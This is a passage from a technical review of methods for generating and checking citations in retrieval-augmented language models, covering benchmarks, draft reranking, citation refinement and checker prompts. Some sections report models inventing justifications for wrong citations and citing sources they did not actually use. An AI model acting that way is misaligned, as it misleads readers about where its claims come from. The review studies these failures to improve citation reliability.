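| ALCE | 0.319 / 0.340 | 0.340 / 0.620 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.167 / 0.093 | 0.577 / 0.780 |
| REASONS | 0.282 / 0.272 | 0.802 / 0.814 |
| FEVER | 0.769 / 0.671 | 0.702 / 0.754 |

"Citation correctness" combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are on the reference list, with recall, the share of the reference list that the model cited. "Coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. Neither score measures whether the answer is correct. Recall and coverage have nearly identical definitions, but CEG, a method that retrieves evidence for a draft and then attaches and checks citations, had a recall of 0.318 and a coverage of 0.748 on ALCE. Saxena and colleagues don't explain the difference.

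Adding citations afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets but lower citation correctness on three. This is consistent with finding more of the right sources but also adding more wrong ones. That tradeoff may suit someone who wants to see all the relevant sources better than someone checking a single claim.

On ALCE, the highest citation correctness (0.881) came from a version of citing afterwards that used no retrieval. Its prompt has the model answer and add citations in the same response, so citing isn't really a separate step. The result is probably an error or an effect of the scoring, because the same version scored only 0.040 on LongBench-Cite and 0.029 on REASONS, and the ALCE score contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most.

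Saxena and colleagues also tested CoT Citation, which has the model reason before it answers. Compared with ordinary retrieval with citations added during writing, it raised citation correctness on FEVER from 0.769 to 0.937, but coverage fell from 0.702 to 0.272. On ALCE, citation correctness fell from 0.319 to 0.205, and the time per question rose from 6.5 to 17.2 seconds. Reasoning first does not reliably improve citation for a model this small.

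These findings need not conflict with the 2023 results of Gao and colleagues, who measured whether a passage supports a sentence. Saxena and colleagues measured whether a citation is on a reference list. They also used a stronger search, with a second model to rerank the results, and had a language model attach the citations. In the 2023 study, a retriever attached the closest passage.

The drafts may have differed as well. For ALCE and LongBench-Cite, Saxena and colleagues first generated an answer without citations, but they don't say whether the model saw the passages when writing it. If it did, its answers would be easier to match with sources than those ChatGPT wrote from memory. On FEVER, the model that added citations afterwards was given a finished claim, so it didn't have to write an answer.

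A fair comparison would give both methods the same passages and vary only the point at which the model cites. *MPR-CiteG* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to write from ten documents, then prompts it again to choose a source for each sentence, but does not compare this with using a single prompt.

### Quoting or rewording the evidence

Worledge and colleagues also tested how closely an answer should follow its sources. They used 480 questions, including real Google searches, requests for medical advice, questions that combine several facts, and requests to explain something to a third-grader. The system chose its evidence first:

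1. GPT-4 received relevant excerpts and wrote an answer made mostly of word-for-word quotations. The system kept the one of ten drafts with the fewest unquoted words.
2. GPT-4 rewrote this quoted answer in three ways, without seeing the excerpts again. One version paraphrased it, one condensed it without adding claims, and one could add new information.
3. Another prompt matched each rewritten sentence with quotations from the first answer.

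The table also includes the answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources. The support figures come from the raters' judgments.

| Answer | Words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Condensed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| With added information | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| Written without sources, cited afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |

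In the three rewritten versions, the model also chose its citations after writing, yet 95% or more of the citations supported at least part of the sentence they were attached to. The model had only a few quotations to search, and it had written the answer from them. This suggests that the main problem with citing afterwards is writing the draft without the evidence.

Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, even though the two kinds of answer had almost the same level of support. Sentences written without sources took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. With a quotation, a reader only has to make sure that it isn't out of context, while a paraphrase also requires comparing its meaning with the source. Quotations can still mislead. One answer about property rights in India quoted a sentence that was only one of the options in a multiple-choice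 question.

The raters found the quoted answers less useful. When a quoted answer got less than the top score for usefulness, the paraphrased version got the top score 65% of the time and the condensed version 90% of the time. Many quoted answers were too long. For third-graders, the usual problem was difficult vocabulary, such as "bicameral" and "synodical".

Quotations also can't state a conclusion that no source contains. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave facts about both directors but didn't say whether they did. The condensed version began with "No" and gave their nationalities. Another quoted answer, to a question about who played Jack's mother in the television series *30 Rock*, began "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never named the actress, Elaine Stritch, although her name was in the excerpts.

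Choosing evidence first also makes a system depend more on its search results. The quote-first system declined to answer 44 of 300 questions when it had to find its own sources, mostly because the search found nothing useful. GPT-4 without sources declined only 4. The quote-first system answered every question when the datasets supplied the sources.

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers and researchers, who need to check what they read and can follow the original wording. For a patient reading medical records, they recommend paraphrased or condensed answers, which an expert still needs to check. An answer can also combine the two, for example by quoting a medicine's dose and explaining the rest in simpler words.

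## Selecting among drafts and correcting citations

Once a model has written a cited answer, a system can generate more drafts and keep the best one, or it can correct the citations in the first draft. Most of these methods use a program to check whether a passage supports a sentence, so the program's mistakes carry over into their results.

### Keeping the best of four drafts

Gao and colleagues' selection method, RERANK, ranks finished answers rather than passages. The program runs the same prompt four times with random sampling so that the drafts differ. It then uses the entailment model to compute each draft's citation recall and returns the draft with the highest score. The table compares one ChatGPT draft with the best of four, both with five full passages.

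| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 → 40.2 | 73.6 → 84.8 | 72.5 → 81.6 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 → 22.8 | 20.5 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 21.4 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 → 11.4 | 51.1 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 67.8 |

Selecting among drafts improved ChatGPT's citations on ASQA and ELI5 more than any other method in the study, and correctness barely changed. On QAMPARI, selection hardly helped. Taking the highest of four scores raises the average unless the scores are nearly equal, so ChatGPT's four lists for each question probably had almost the same recall.

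The automatic scores overstate the gain because the same entailment model selected and graded the drafts. On ASQA, recall rose by 4.6 points in the human evaluation and 8.6 points by the automatic measure. On ELI5, the gains were closer, at 8.9 and 10.2 points respectively.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft favors drafts that the entailment model happens to overrate. Suppose each of four drafts has four sentences, three of them supported, and the entailment model misjudges 15% of sentences at random, which is about its error rate in the human evaluation. Every draft has a true recall of 75%, but on average a single draft would score 68% and the best of four would score 83%. Real drafts do differ in quality, so part of the measured gain is real.

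### How a short draft can win

Four possible drafts for the question about American independence show how leaving out a hard-to-support sentence can win:

| Draft | Content | Supported sentences | Citation recall | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Declaration, treaty, and an unsupported sentence about taxes | 2 of 3 | 67% | 100% |
| B | Declaration, and the treaty with the wrong passage cited | 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% |
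| C | Declaration only | 1 of 1 | 100% | 50% |
| D | Declaration, British recognition, treaty, and an uncited sentence about the war | 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% |

RERANK would return draft C, which leaves out the treaty. Ranking drafts by the number of supported sentences instead of their share would select draft D, but that rule favors padded drafts. A builder could also exclude drafts much shorter than the others before comparing recall. The problem was small on average in the 2023 tests, where correctness fell by 0.2 points on ASQA and 0.6 on ELI5.

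Draft B has the lowest recall, yet changing one passage number would make it a complete and fully supported answer.

### Sampling the citations instead of the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, keep the text fixed and sample only the citations, so a draft can't win by leaving something out. For each statement *r*, the model proposes ten sets of source sentences. If *C* is all the source text and *E* is one of these sets, its score is

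log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

The score is high if the model is likely to write the statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to write it without them. For example, if these two probabilities were 0.16 and 0.02, the score would be log 8, or about 2.1. If another source sentence repeated the same fact, removing *E* might lower the probability only to 0.15, and the score would be close to zero. Citing both sentences would therefore score higher.

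Selecting citations by the SelfCite score raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 on five tasks with long documents. GPT-4o graded the citations, so the same score was not used for both selection and grading. On HotpotQA, choosing the citations to which the model gave the highest probability lowered F1 from 64.1 to 63.4, while choosing by the SelfCite score raised it to 68.8.

Chuang and colleagues used a Llama model already fine-tuned to cite, so the gain may be different for a model that is only prompted to cite. The method also needs the model's probability for a given text, which many hosted models don't provide.

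### Correcting the passage numbers

Generate-then-Refine, by Qian and colleagues, corrects errors like the one in draft B. A second model, the refiner, receives the question, the retrieved passages and one sentence of the answer. It returns only the numbers of the passages the sentence should cite. For the treaty sentence, it should replace citation 2 with citation 3. The refiner can add and remove citations but can't change the text, so the answer's correctness stays the same.

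The answering model can stay frozen, but the refiner is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Qian and colleagues first tried to make training examples by adding and deleting citations in an existing dataset, but the dataset's original citations weren't good enough. Instead, they had an entailment model test every combination of passages for each sentence and used the combinations that supported the sentence.

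The table shows the original ALCE scores for four prompted models, before and after refinement. The models received passages selected to contain the answers.

| Model | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6 → 53.8 | 51.9 → 55.8 | 23.3 → 23.7 | 24.9 → 39.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 → 42.3 | 33.5 → 67.3 | 15.8 → 28.3 | 39.1 → 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.4 → 65.4 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 43.0 → 42.9 | 46.5 → 55.4 |
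| Qwen2-7B | 56.8 → 65.8 | 57.6 → 66.2 | 35.4 → 42.8 | 41.7 → 60.7 |

Refinement helped Llama-2-7B the most, since its citations were the worst to begin with. For GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, refinement mainly removed bad citations. Refinement can't fix the citations for a sentence that no passage supports, and about three quarters of GPT-3.5-turbo's sentences on ELI5 still lacked full support afterwards.

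The entailment model that made the training labels also scored the results, so the refiner might only have learned to produce what that model scores highly. Qian and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. The scores were quite different but also showed an improvement.

A prompted refiner would be simpler, but every model that Qian and colleagues tried with a few examples made the citations significantly worse.

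### Correction without training

A later attempt at prompting did somewhat better. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested several ways of correcting citations in a commercial question-answering system. When the main model cited a source that didn't support a fact, the fact was in another retrieved document about 80% of the time, so the model had usually cited the wrong source instead of inventing the fact. The correction program replaces the citations for each fact with the same number of citations to the best-matching documents.

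| Matching method | Change in facts correctly cited | Delay per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 seconds |
| Shared words and relevance to the question | +13.6% | 0.015 seconds |
| Fine-tuned matching model | +13.7% | 0.389 seconds |
| Prompted language model | +7.0% | 1.586 seconds |

The changes are relative to the uncorrected answers, and 90% of the delays were no longer than the times shown. Prompting helped less than counting shared words and took about 100 times as long. However, the prompt asked only for the number of the best document, with no reasoning, and the model that did the matching had also made the errors. A stronger model might do much better.

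The test used only 50 questions. For another model, which already cited well, the method based on shared words and relevance reduced the number of correctly cited facts. The program also always returns a document, even when a fact has no source.

Goo and colleagues handle that case with a guard for scientific answers, which needs no new training:

1. A small, existing model checks each sentence against the passage it cites.
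2. If the passage doesn't support the sentence, BM25 finds the most similar of the other retrieved passages.
3. The small model checks this passage too. If it supports the sentence, the program moves the citation.
4. Otherwise, the program marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

The claim that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information originally cited a source that mentioned only training on sensitive data. The guard moved the citation to a passage about such an attack. On questions with known evidence, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. The check in step 3 is essential because a contradicting passage can share as many words with a sentence as a supporting one.

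In real answers, Goo and colleagues found that most unsupported claims had no better source among the retrieved passages. Maheshwari and colleagues found the opposite in their system, so a builder should inspect a sample of errors before deciding whether to work on correcting citations or improving retrieval.

The guard also lets the builder choose what share of bad citations to catch. Given *n* citations known to be bad, the program sorts them by the small model's support score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of bad citations, it uses the score at position *k* as its cutoff, where

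*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 bad examples and a target of catching 90% of bad citations, *k* is 90, so the program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest-scoring example. The program meets this target on average if future bad citations resemble the examples. When Goo and colleagues set the cutoff using easy examples, it caught only 37% of the harder errors that people had labeled. The examples should therefore come from the system's own mistakes.

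Other recent methods rewrite the answer or repair only its format. *VeriCite* has a model examine each passage separately and then merge the supported statements into a new answer. Merging can introduce new errors, so the final text needs another check. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses a repair prompt when an answer has no valid citation. The prompt names the violation and tells the model to keep the substance of the answer and cite only IDs from the search results. Of Grok's 219 answers, 121 needed this repair, while none of the GPT models' answers in the main runs did. *FineRef* (2026) teaches a model to find and correct its own citation errors, but through fine-tuning rather than prompting.

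The editing instructions that Xu and colleagues wrote for citation scoring are a useful starting point for prompting a model to correct citations. Under these instructions, the model deletes or adds one citation at a time and gives a reason for each edit, such as "misleading", "redundant" or missing evidence. A program could then apply only some edits, for example removing misleading citations but keeping redundant ones for readers who want all the evidence.

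### Combining citations with attention and retrieval

Buchmann and Gurevych use signals from inside the model in a method called CITENTION. It gives each document a score from each of three kinds of source:

- **The model's own citations.** The score is the probability the model gave to the citation when it wrote it, or zero if it didn't cite the document.
- **Attention.** While writing, a model gives different weights to different parts of its input. These attention values show how strongly each document affected the processing of the answer.
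- **Retrieval.** BM25 and a dense retriever compare the document with the question and the answer.

The program multiplies each score by a fitted weight, adds the results, and cites the documents with the highest totals. The example below uses invented numbers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, to show how this could help with the question about the coup in Kinshasa.

| Document | Own citation | Attention | Retrieval | Total |
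|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the coup in Kinshasa | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Names Kinshasa as the capital | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Irrelevant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

The model alone would have cited the irrelevant document. With the combined score, the program cites the two documents that are needed.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested six models with 1 to 70 billion weights on their own benchmark, CITECONTROL, and on two sets of long documents. Combining all the methods improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% on average, in relative terms. Attention was better at finding the document that stated the answer, while retrieval was better at finding earlier links in a chain of facts. But on the long documents, the combination did not always beat the best single method.

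The language model stays frozen, but the builder needs labeled examples to fit the weights and access to the model's attention values, which rules out most models available only through a company's API. The scores only rank the documents, so the program must also decide how many to cite.

### What a checking model misses

A builder without such access can still prompt a second model to check each citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Verma replaced the cited case with another or changed only the page number. The checker received the paragraph with the citation marked and, for page citations, the text of the cited page.

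| Checker | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, opinions | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, briefs | 100.0% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, opinions | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, briefs | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

A different case is usually about a different subject, while another page of the same case often uses the same legal vocabulary. In one example, the paragraph quoted a court as writing that "statements must be analyzed in context". The substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar.

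GPT-5 gave an invented justification of this kind for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. Some of the other misses may not be errors, because a neighboring page can also support the claim. Legal analysts agreed with the labels in 84% to 88% of cases.

Verma then changed the prompt, instructing the checker to look for any quoted words on the page, to judge support for the specific claim instead of the general subject, and not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. Verma also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. On court opinions, GPT-5 with the new prompt caught 68.8% of wrong pages but also rejected 16.9% of good citations.

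Suppose an opinion has 100 page citations, of which 10 are wrong. With the original prompt, GPT-5 would catch five or six of the wrong ones and reject about 10 good ones. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about seven and reject 15 good ones. More reasoning had a better effect on GPT-5.4, which caught 59.8% of wrong pages instead of 48.5% and rejected slightly fewer good citations.

### What to show and ask the checker

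When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A text search finds these errors without a language model, but it must allow for differences in punctuation and for words the writer left out.

For everything else, the checker needs to see the original text of all the passages the sentence cites together, not summaries. Goo and colleagues found that cutting passages off after a fixed length made the share of unsupported citations look several times higher. In *CiteGuard* (2025), letting the checker read whole papers instead of searching for relevant parts raised accuracy by 3.07% but doubled the number of tokens.

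Incomplete background records can mislead a checker. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked models whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a record of which documents had been replaced. When a replacement was missing from the record, the models caught fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts. Labeling the record as incomplete largely corrected this for three of the four models, but their false alarms also returned.

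Each judging prompt should ask about only one property. Leung and colleagues used separate prompts for relevance and support, but the relevance prompt also asked about supporting information, and the judges often disagreed about sources that were on the right subject but contradicted the claim. Clear categories may help. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) had a model judge separately whether a legal source exists, whether the text represents it faithfully, and whether it applies. The model's labels agreed closely with an expert's (a kappa of 0.82).

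The following untested prompt puts these points together:

```
Decide whether the passages show that the claim is true.
Use only the passages. Being about the same subject is
not enough. Read the passages together if there are several.
```

1. Copy the exact words that support the claim. If there
   are none, write NONE.
2. List every name, date, number or condition in the claim
   that the passages do not establish. If there are none,
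   write NONE.
3. Write FULL, PARTIAL or NO.

SENTENCE BEFORE THE CLAIM (for context only)
{previous sentence}

CLAIM
{sentence without its citations}

PASSAGES
{title and full text of every cited passage}
```

A program then searches the passages for the words copied in step 1. If they aren't there, it ignores the verdict and flags the citation. This catches invented quotations, but the checker can still copy real words that don't support the claim.

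### Calls and tokens

The estimates below are for a three-sentence answer with one citation per sentence, written from five 100-word passages. Writing one draft without demonstrations takes one call and about 1,100 tokens.

| Procedure | Additional work | Additional tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four drafts | 3 drafts and 12 entailment checks | 5,700 |
| SelfCite selection | 30 citation samples and about 29 scoring passes | 20,000 |
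| Matching shared words | No model calls | 0 |
| Generate-then-Refine | 3 refiner calls | 2,700 |
| Guard | 3 checks, plus 1 for each failed citation | 600, plus 200 for each failure |
| CITENTION | 1 pass over the prompt and answer, plus retrieval | 1,100 |
| Prompted checker | 3 calls | 1,400 |

The compute needed per token depends on the model. The guard's checker has only 3 billion weights, while a prompted checker may need as much per token as the answering model. SelfCite's compute also grows quickly with document length, because about half of its scoring passes process nearly the whole source text. Checking several sentences in one call would avoid repeating the instruction and any shared passages, but Leung and colleagues used a separate call for each judgment and did not test how combining them affects accuracy.

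Human review can cost more than any of these calls. At its 90% setting, the guard flagged about 3% of the citations from one scientific system and 6% from another. At those rates, a reviewer would have to check about 9 to 18 citations in a report with 300. A cutoff set with harder examples would flag more.

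## Which citations models still get wrong

Most models now cite correctly when a single document answers the question. They do much worse when the support is spread over several documents, and their usual mistake is to omit a citation rather than give a wrong one.

### One document or several

Buchmann and Gurevych built their benchmark, CITECONTROL, to compare these cases. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know in advance which ones are the evidence. They gave 18 models a prompt with three example answers and scored citations by filtered recall, which counts only the questions a model answered correctly. The questions come from four datasets:

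- **RepliQA:** one document contains the answer word for word.
- **BoolQ-M:** one document settles a yes-or-no question. The names in it are invented, so models can't answer from memory.
- **MuSiQue:** the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs.
- **NeoQA:** the answer depends on two invented news articles. Some questions chain two facts, and others ask for the time between two events.

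| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

Every model with more than 3 billion weights scored above 95 on RepliQA and BoolQ-M. On MuSiQue, only the two GPT-5 models scored above 80. Even GPT-5.2 left out some of the evidence for about 30% of the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly, compared with about 54% for GPT-OSS-120B and 89% for Llama-3.3-70B.

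Larger models don't always cite better. Llama-3.3-70B scored below Llama-3.1-8B, though each model's score covers a different set of questions. A dense retriever given the question and the correct answer scored 70.4 on MuSiQue, higher than 13 of the 18 models. It had an advantage because it always returned as many documents as the scoring allowed, while the models usually cited too few.

### The missing link in the Kinshasa example

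A complete answer to the question about the coup in Kinshasa cites document 2, which names the capital, and document 4, which reports the coup. The typical faulty response gives the right date but cites only document 4, so its recall is 50%. A reader can confirm the date in document 4, but not that the coup took place in the country's capital.

Many readers already know that, but they are less likely to know the fact missing from another of the benchmark's examples, "When was the institute that owned The Collegian founded?" A paragraph saying that an institute was founded in 1960 does little to support 1960 as the answer unless another paragraph shows that this institute owned The Collegian.

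When GPT-5.2's citations on MuSiQue were incomplete, it gave one too few on average, and 89% of those it gave were correct. Across models, recall was highest for the document that contained the answer and lower for documents earlier in the reasoning chain.

On NeoQA, most models cited more of the evidence for questions about the time between two events than for chained questions, so the need for two documents doesn't fully explain why models leave out citations. For the time questions, the model has to calculate an answer such as "28 days" from two dates, and neither article contains that answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer, it biases models toward citing only that document.

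### What follows for the prompt

The MuSiQue prompt already included an instruction to provide all paragraphs needed to verify the answer, and its sample answer had two citations, so that wording is not enough by itself. But the prompt also limited the answer to a single phrase with no explanation, which left no room to state the linking fact.

This suggests a different instruction, which Buchmann and Gurevych did not test:

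```
If the answer depends on a fact that connects it to the
question, such as which city is the capital, state that fact
in its own sentence and cite the passage that gives it.
```

The answer would then read: "Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo [2]. A coup took place in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004 [4]." Each sentence now needs to cite only one document, which models do well.

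Demanding more citations risks adding incorrect ones. For most models, later citations in a response were less likely to be correct than the first, although the GPT models stayed accurate throughout. Models that came closer to the right number of citations tended to have lower precision.

### Longer answers

The answers in CITECONTROL average six words or fewer, so near-perfect scores on RepliQA are weak evidence of how well models cite in a report of several paragraphs. Buchmann and Gurevych also had six models summarize US government reports in up to 15 sentences and cite paragraphs for each sentence. For the four models with at least 8 billion weights, the models' own citations supported only 43% to 59% of the sentences, as measured with the entailment model TRUE.

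The report often contained support that the model didn't cite. Llama-3.3-70B's citations supported 43.1% of its sentences, but two paragraphs chosen by BM25 for each sentence supported 83.9%. The comparison probably favors BM25, because the model could cite fewer than two paragraphs. For Qwen3-32B, BM25 did no better than the model, supporting 48.2% of sentences compared with the model's 48.3%. A simple search therefore won't necessarily repair every model's citations, even on the same documents.

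Newer systems still make citation errors on questions that combine several pieces of evidence. *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, compares eight systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every system had a citation accuracy of at least 0.703 on simple lookups, but on questions that combine evidence, accuracy ranged from 0.444 to 0.821. The answers to these harder questions still scored at least 4.4 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

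The evidence on answers that synthesize several passages is weaker. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a scientific question-answering competition, answers from frontier models scored well for similar wording but poorly for grounding in the retrieved passages. Gemma-4-31B's answers were better grounded but had lower citation precision. Two correction methods, including CiteFix by Maheshwari and colleagues, produced no statistically significant improvement in grounding. All the grounding scores came from one automatic judge that nobody had calibrated against human ratings.

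### Which sentences models choose to cite

A model that doesn't cite every sentence has to choose which ones need a source. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, compared these choices with people's. They paired 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged for problems such as vague wording or an unsourced medical claim. For each pair, a person chose the sentence that needed a citation more. After removing broken sentences, they gave the remaining 2,596 pairs to 11 models.

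People most often wanted citations for medical sentences, and the stronger models tended to agree. But the best model, DeepSeek, matched the human choice only 62.7% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. The highest score a model could realistically reach may be well below 100%.

The table shows how often people and some of the models chose a sentence of a given kind.

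| | Contains a number | Contains a person's name | Tagged "citation needed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 48.5% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.7% | 41.3% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 48.0% | 43.9% | 64.5% |

All 11 models chose sentences with numbers or names for citation less often than people did. The largest shortfall relative to the human rate was 22.6% for numbers and 20.1% for names, though GPT-5 and Claude almost matched people on numbers. Ando and Harada write that people typically demand citations for names, but their figures show only a slight preference, since people chose sentences with names barely more than half the time.

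Most models too often chose sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed". Ando and Harada attribute this to Wikipedia text in the training data, which contains many examples of the tag.

The study used isolated Wikipedia sentences and forced choices, so it doesn't measure how often models leave numbers uncited in their own answers. A prompt that requires a citation for every factual sentence leaves little choice about what to cite. If the prompt asks for only the most important citations, it makes sense to list numbers, names and medical claims as always needing one. This advice is an inference from the study, which changed the models' preferences through fine-tuning, not prompting.

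### Citing a document because it contains the right words

A citation can also be attached to a statement that the model produced from memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, looked for signs of this in Command-R+. This model from the company Cohere has 104 billion weights, and Cohere trained it to answer from documents with citations. The test had four steps:

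1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. A program copied the cited words, usually about four tokens, to the end of another document. In this case it added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
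4. If the same words appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for them.

In the example, the model cited the Nixon text alongside the two original passages.

| Document that received the words | Answers with the same words | Citations of the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
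| Cited before for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

As a check, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. It produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% or more when given documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore probably did not contain enough information to answer the question.

The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, as in Khan and Bhuyan's test with the Batman cartoon. The 57% figure applies only to documents that the researchers had altered to get them cited, so it isn't the share of ordinary citations that models attach to answers from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have taken the name from passages 1 and 2 and then cited an extra document.

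### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines the decision inside Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured the effect on *d*, the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

effect = (*d* after copying − *d* with the irrelevant document) / (*d* with the relevant document − *d* with the irrelevant document).

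Copying values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one has an effect of 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for citing.

One document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" Copying the values for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though both runs used the same question. The values for the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the most effect. Citing therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same name, and may be partly separate from the process that produces the answer.

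Matching names can't easily explain the missing citation in the Kinshasa example, because the uncited document mentions the country named in the question. The study's analysis of name matching used only one document per question, so it couldn't show how a model chooses between several.

In another test with several documents, using 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, Llama cited exactly the required documents, with none missing or extra, in only 0.1% of cases. Strengthening the components involved in citing raised this to 2.4%. The measure is strict and missed some citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1". The study also covers only one fairly small model. It didn't trace how Llama produced its answers, so it can't show how often Llama ignored a document and answered from memory.

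### Changing a fact to see whether the answer follows

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested reliance more directly, using frozen models and the ALCE prompts. After a model answered an ASQA question, a program found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked the question again.

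The researchers counted a claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and from memory if it contained the original. For example, they changed a year in the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave 1977 and cited three passages. When they altered passages about the iPhone, the model used the false date and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

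| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory that had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited claims from memory about as readily as claims from the passages, so a citation is not evidence that the model used the source. These rates are far below 57% mainly because Abbas and colleagues measured which number a model repeats rather than whether it cites a planted phrase. Their first results were too high, at 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, because the program had left the original year in some passage titles.

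The rates depend on how believable the false number is. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory was 4.6% when the program moved a year by two to five years, and 16.3% when it moved the year by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes reported the false date but added that it looked wrong, and the researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages.

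Qwen2.5-7B also drew more of its claims from memory when the prompt included demonstrations, 12.6% with four compared with 5.4% with none. This is another reason to leave demonstrations out for a current model that follows the citation format without them. The number of passages, from one to ten, had no clear effect on how many claims came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also found that four entailment models could not distinguish between claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. They argue that no check of whether a passage supports a claim can do this, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true when the passage does agree, but in their experiment the cited passages no longer contained the number in the claim, so a good checker should have rejected many of these citations. The result is better evidence that the entailment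 models miss wrong numbers than that no check can detect answers from memory.

### Why reliance matters to some readers

A reader who can't judge a source often trusts an answer because the source has a good reputation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* gives the example of a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. A patient may assume from the citation that the system consulted the document. The concern is greatest for people who use AI as their main source of information and lack the expertise to check it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how misleading citations affect trust.

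Whether a model relies on the passages it cites also matters when sources change. If a hospital replaces an old guideline in its collection, a model that answers from memory may repeat the old dose and cite the new guideline. The test by Abbas and colleagues simulates this situation.

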